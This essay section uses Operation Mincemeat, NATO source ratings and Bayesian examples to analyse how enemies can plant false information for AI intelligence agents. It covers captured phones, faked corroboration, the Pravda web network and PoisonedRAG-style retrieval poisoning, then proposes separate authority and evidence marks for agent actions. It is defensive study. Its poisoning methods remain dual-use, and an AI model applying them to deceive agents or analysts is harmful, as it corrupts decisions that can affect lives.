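### Operation Mincemeat

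In the spring of 1943, as the Allies prepared to invade Sicily, British intelligence wanted the Germans to expect the invasion elsewhere. The National WWII Museum's *Secret Agents, Secret Armies* describes how a submarine released a corpse dressed as a Royal Marines officer off Huelva in Spain, where local officers favoured Germany. His briefcase held a letter from one British general to another about a coming attack on Greece, which presented Sicily as a diversion. A second letter joked about sardines to suggest Sardinia. His pockets held theatre ticket stubs, tailor's bills and a receipt for an engagement ring. Spanish officials took the letters out of their envelopes, and the contents reached German intelligence.

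Neither letter contained instructions for a German officer. The Germans valued them because the writers seemed not to expect an enemy to read them, which is also why armies still value captured documents.

Far Outliers' *Nazi Intelligence Failure in 1943?* (2026) reproduces part of Ben Macintyre's history of the operation. The German army's chief intelligence analyst, Alexis von Roenne, wrote on 11 May that the discovery and the letters themselves were "absolutely convincing proof" that the letters were reliable. His office usually distrusted uncorroborated reports from the Abwehr, the military intelligence service that supplied the letters. The Germans had not examined the body, and they had held the original letters for only an hour. Macintyre suggests that von Roenne hated Hitler and may have passed the letters on knowing they were false, but this is speculation.

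The letters also fitted the Germans' existing belief that the Allies would attack Greece or nearby islands, according to History of War's *Operation Mincemeat*. Hitler sent a panzer division from France to Greece, and seven infantry divisions followed from Italy, according to the National WWII Museum. The historian Michael Howard called Mincemeat perhaps the most successful single deception of the war, but he thought Hitler's existing obsession with the Balkans did more to shape the campaign. It is therefore hard to know how many of those divisions would have moved anyway.

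Naming Sicily as the diversion also made any genuine sign of an attack there look to the Germans like part of the deception. An enemy could do the same to the workshop agent. Suppose the drones are really built in an old bakery, and a planted message says that the courier's friends leave lights on there at night to draw attention away from the garage. An agent that believes the message will discount a true satellite report about the bakery.

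### What the agent's defences do with a lie

Most of the defences do not stop the false grid square. The quarantined reader extracts it accurately, and the checker finds it well formed and inside the search area. The integrity labels hold it at level 0, but they would do the same to a true grid square from the same phone.

The labels also let the agent write the false location into its case notes, where an officer will read it. Narisetty and colleagues call this a text-to-text harm and point out that checking an agent's actions does not stop a poisoned document from leading to a misleading summary. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such harms from their aims. This limit is reasonable for an office assistant, but it leaves out most of what intelligence agencies use language models for.

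### How intelligence services rate reports

Intelligence services faced this problem long before language models, and they rate reports to deal with it. NATO uses a scale that British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War, with a letter for the source and a number for the information. These are the 2003 definitions, shortened from the text that Dragos reproduces.

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
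| --- | --- |
| A: tried and trusted | 1: confirmed, and certainly from a different source than the existing information |
| B: successful in the past, with some doubt in this case | 2: probably true, judging by earlier reports, though the sources may not be independent |
| C: used occasionally, with some confidence | 3: possibly true, because it fits the target's known behaviour |
| D: wrong more often than not | 4: doubtful, because it tends to conflict with earlier reports |
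| E: unworthy of any confidence | 5: improbable, because it contradicts earlier reports |
| F: never used before | 6: impossible to judge, because there is nothing to compare it with |

The army has never used the courier's phone as a source, so it gets an F. The message about the garage fits what the army knows about a man who delivers drone parts, so it gets a 3. The Mincemeat letters would have deserved about the same rating, or an F2 from an analyst impressed by how well they matched earlier reports.

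An enemy can manipulate both the letter and the number in a rating. A service that runs double agents, as Britain did with German spies in the Second World War, can let an agent report the truth for a year to earn a good letter, then use him for one important lie. The number is vulnerable too, because a claim can get a 2 partly from the quantity of earlier reports, even when nobody can guarantee that they are independent.

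US agencies also have written standards, including Intelligence Community Directive 203, which lists nine elements of good analytic work. The first is describing the quality and credibility of sources. Analysts must also express their uncertainty, separate the underlying information from their own assumptions, and consider alternatives. A companion directive, 206, covers how reports cite and describe their sources. Analysts may need to describe a source's access and motives, and the possibility of deception. An agent's summary that gives the garage's location without saying that it came from one message on one phone would fail these standards, even if the summary were fluent and accurate.

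### How consistently analysts use the ratings

Under NATO's rules, analysts must judge the source and the information independently. But Baker and others found in 1968 that people mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. Later work suggests that they treat a reliable source as a sign that the information is true. This habit helps an enemy who has cultivated a trusted source, and it makes a true message on an enemy's phone look less credible than it should.

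In 1975, Samet tested whether US Army captains interpreted the codes consistently. The captains were given reports with ratings such as A3 and C1 and chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. In a separate task, they gave a probability for each rating. In a third of the cases, a captain's probabilities either contradicted his choice or did not favor either camp.

Mixed ratings may be the hardest to use. Mandel and others (2023) found that analysts who judged the same item twice were more consistent when the two halves of its rating agreed, as in A1 or E5, than when they clashed, as in A5 or E1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) noted that this result may be flawed, because the measure of error tends to be smaller for extreme judgements and matching codes produce the most extreme ones. They ran new experiments, using a measure that doesn't favour extremes, on 175 non-experts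 and 74 analysts, only 62% of whom said they were familiar with the scales. If mixed ratings are harder to use, captured material will cause more trouble than most, because a phone seized from a hostile source often contains true information.

### How ratings differ from integrity levels

A credibility rating and an integrity level can look alike because a computer can attach either one to a message, but new evidence affects them differently.

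| | Integrity level | Source and credibility rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it describes | Who could have written or altered the message | How far to believe it |
| An independent report agrees | Stays the same | Can rise |
| A better report contradicts it | Stays the same | Can fall |
| What a high mark allows | Use in actions that require that level | Nothing by itself |

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films men carrying drone frames out of the garage. The courier's message now rates F1, because a separate source has confirmed it. Its integrity level correctly stays at 0, because the film confirms only one sentence. If the next sentence on the phone tells any language model to nominate a clinic as a target, the film gives the army no reason to obey it.

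Information can also rate high on the first scale and low on the second. The courier's address, which the clerk mistyped, has integrity level 2, but an analyst who has just watched the courier go home to a different street would rate it 5, improbable.

### Three reports or one

Corroboration can raise a rating a long way, so the enemy has a good reason to fake it. Suppose the officer begins by giving the garage a 10% chance of being the workshop, which is odds of 1 to 9. Three captured phones each contain a message that names the garage, and such a message is four times likelier if the claim is true (these numbers are invented). If the three owners learned about the garage independently, each message multiplies the odds by four:

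1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9, a probability of 64/73, or about 88%.

If two of the owners merely forwarded the third man's message, their copies add nothing:

1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

An officer who sees three phones that agree can't tell from the number of messages which case he is in.

Even 31% is too generous if the enemy may have planted the original. The factor of four came from comparing two chances. Say that a phone of this kind names the garage 40% of the time if the workshop is there, and 10% of the time if it isn't. Now add a 20% chance that, if the workshop is elsewhere, the enemy has put the garage's location on every phone he expects to lose. For k phones that all name the garage, the chances become:

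- if the claim is true, 0.4ᵏ
- if the claim is false, 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ᵏ

| Phones that name the garage | Independent and honest | Copies of one honest message | Enemy may have planted it on all of them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 14% |
| 2 | 64% | 31% | 8% |
| 3 | 88% | 31% | 3% |

In the last column, each extra phone makes the claim less believable. Even if the claim were true, three honest phones would all mention the garage only 6.4% of the time, whereas a planted message is on every phone, so perfect agreement suggests planting. This result depends on how often honest phones mention the garage. If they did so 80% of the time when the claim was true and 20% when it was false, each message would still be four times likelier when the claim was true, but three phones would put the claim's probability at 22%. In both cases, the probability is far below 88%.

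Integrity levels can't show whether messages have independent writers, because three messages at level 0 have a minimum of 0 either way. A record of where each message came from can show this. Software can compare wording and photographs, follow forwarding marks, and check which message existed first. The FIDES labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of information would also help, because two messages whose lists overlap may have the same author. The labels wouldn't show that two couriers had heard the same rumour in a café, and comparing wording may miss a lie that an enemy has had a model write in three different styles.

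NATO's definition of a rating of 1 requires the analyst to be certain that the information comes from a different source, so three phones with matching information don't qualify until someone has established that they are independent.

### Planting material on the public web

An adversary can publish the same claim thousands of times on the public web for almost nothing. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin channels in dozens of languages. Few people read these sites. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that they were meant for the software that collects text for language models.

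NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots in March 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim neutrally, then with a question that assumed the claim was true, and then as someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. Two of the three kinds of question pushed the chatbots towards the falsehood, so a third is a poor estimate of how often an analyst asking neutral questions would get a false answer.

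Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, audited four chatbots and got much lower figures. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They concluded that chatbots cite the network mainly when few credible sources discuss a claim, and found little evidence of successful manipulation. Developers have since replaced the models in both audits, so neither audit's figures describe current models.

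The second explanation is more convincing for ordinary news, but it offers the army little reassurance. Hardly any credible pages discuss a garage in a small town, so the workshop agent would often be searching for subjects on which an adversary's pages have the least competition. It may not matter to the officer whether an enemy deliberately wrote for language models or just published the only page on the subject.

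### Whether models notice

Experiments suggest that older models judged evidence poorly. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models conflicting web pages about contested questions. The models favoured pages that seemed relevant to the question and mostly ignored features that people use to judge quality, such as scientific references and a neutral tone. An enemy can easily make a page seem relevant by repeating the question he expects the agent to ask.

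In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues added five false passages per question to collections of millions of texts. Software then searched the collection and gave a model the closest matches. The model returned the attackers' chosen answer about 90% of the time. The passages only had to match the question and support the wrong answer, so they didn't need to contain commands. Because all five came from the same attacker, their agreement was no stronger evidence than a single passage. A-MemGuard, the memory defence that relies on agreement, was vulnerable to the same tactic.

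Current models are much better at many tasks and may well be better at this one, but common ways of scoring them don't show that they are. *GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 5,525 questions based on 415 public intelligence and policy reports. The graders score each answer strictly against the passages that the software retrieved, so a model that faithfully repeats a false report would get full marks. The collection may also include the same report from two publishers, since Solopova and colleagues did not test for duplicates. An agent could count such a report twice without affecting its score.

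The threat-analysis benchmark by Chen and colleagues has a similar gap in its search stage. A second model compares each page an agent finds with the original article and counts the page as useful if it adds something new and valuable, so a planted page full of invented details could score well. In the company's actual workflow, analysts judge the quality of each document, and the process uses outside databases and human experts to catch errors.

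Palmieri and colleagues found that researchers have studied collection and analysis far more than verification. More than twenty studies named invented facts as a concern, but only one measured how often they occurred across an entire open-source intelligence system, from start to finish. It reported a rate of 4%, under favourable conditions that others can't reproduce. That rate covers only the model's own inventions, and false information from an adversary's pages would add to it.

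### Two marks for each item

The army could give every piece of information two ratings. The first is its authority to instruct the agent, which stays at zero for anything an enemy could have written. The second is its weight as evidence, which can rise or fall as other reports arrive. The courier's message could then become highly credible and still have no authority to instruct the agent.

The two marks have to work together in a particular way. For a call that relies on a claim from the phone, the software could apply this rule:

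allow the call if authority(order) ≥ r and weight(claim) ≥ w.

Here r and w are the minimum marks the army sets for that tool. The rule requires both, so strong evidence can never start an action that no officer ordered. If meeting either one were enough, an enemy could trigger a drone flight by planting enough consistent messages.

| Action | What needs authority | What evidence could decide | Who sets the evidence mark |
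| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search and translation | Nothing above level 0 | Which lead to follow first | The agent |
| Case note | Nothing above level 0 | How confidently the note words the claim | The agent |
| Entry in the shared intelligence database | The instruction to make the entry | Whether the entry is a reported claim or a confirmed fact | An analyst |
| Reconnaissance flight | The order, time, altitude and search area | Which location inside the search area | An analyst, or software that uses vetted records |
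| Target nomination | The order and the target | Only whether to stop the nomination | An analyst and a second officer |
| Code on an enemy network | The order, the commands and the address | Only whether to stop the operation | An analyst |

The second mark would probably help most in the database row. The agent could write "a message on a captured phone says the workshop is in the garage", with its F3 rating and a link to the original, in an entry that other software still labels level 0. Solopova and colleagues made the same distinction when they generated their questions. They told the model to present claims from narrative-tracking sources as reported, never as fact. Wording the claim as a report lets an analyst find and weigh it, but doesn't make it safe for other agents to obey or rely on.

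For the reconnaissance flight, the second mark becomes a condition for endorsing the location, so the enemy mustn't be able to set it. This means the workshop agent can't be the one to set it. If the agent records the message as F1 after reading the phone, the software should treat "F1" as another untrusted claim. The evidence mark therefore needs its own integrity level, and a drone tool that requires level 2 should accept only ratings at level 2 or above.

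Ordinary software could set some of those ratings by looking up the phone's owner in the vetted database, counting how many reports have demonstrably separate origins, and lowering the weight of a claim that appears only on captured phones. A developer can check such rules, but they are crude, and an enemy who learns them can plan around them. An analyst can weigh subtler things, such as whether the courier would plausibly have known the location, but the studies of NATO's scale suggest that two analysts, or the same analyst on two days, may give different ratings.

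Ratings also have to stay linked to their sources. If the army learns in June that an informant has been lying since March, the software must find every claim whose rating rose because of his reports and lower that rating. It can't do this if the database stores only a single number, with no record of how it was reached.

An enemy can lower the second mark as well as raise it. If he learns that the army has the true location, he can plant three other phones containing different locations, and an analyst who follows the scale may downgrade the true report to doubtful. For a target nomination, wrongly doubting a true report is much better than wrongly trusting a false one, because it delays an attack. For a reconnaissance flight, the delay may let the enemy move the workshop before the drone arrives.

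The second mark would have helped little against Operation Mincemeat, because the person responsible for rating the letters called them proven. A rule against rating a claim as confirmed without a separate source might have helped, if von Roenne's superiors had enforced it.

Physical evidence can also be faked. The army's own drone records the footage, so the recording can have integrity level 2. But if the enemy planted the grid square, he may expect the flight and could leave a few broken drone frames in the garage's yard for the camera. An analyst would do better to look for satellite images of the yard from before the message was written.
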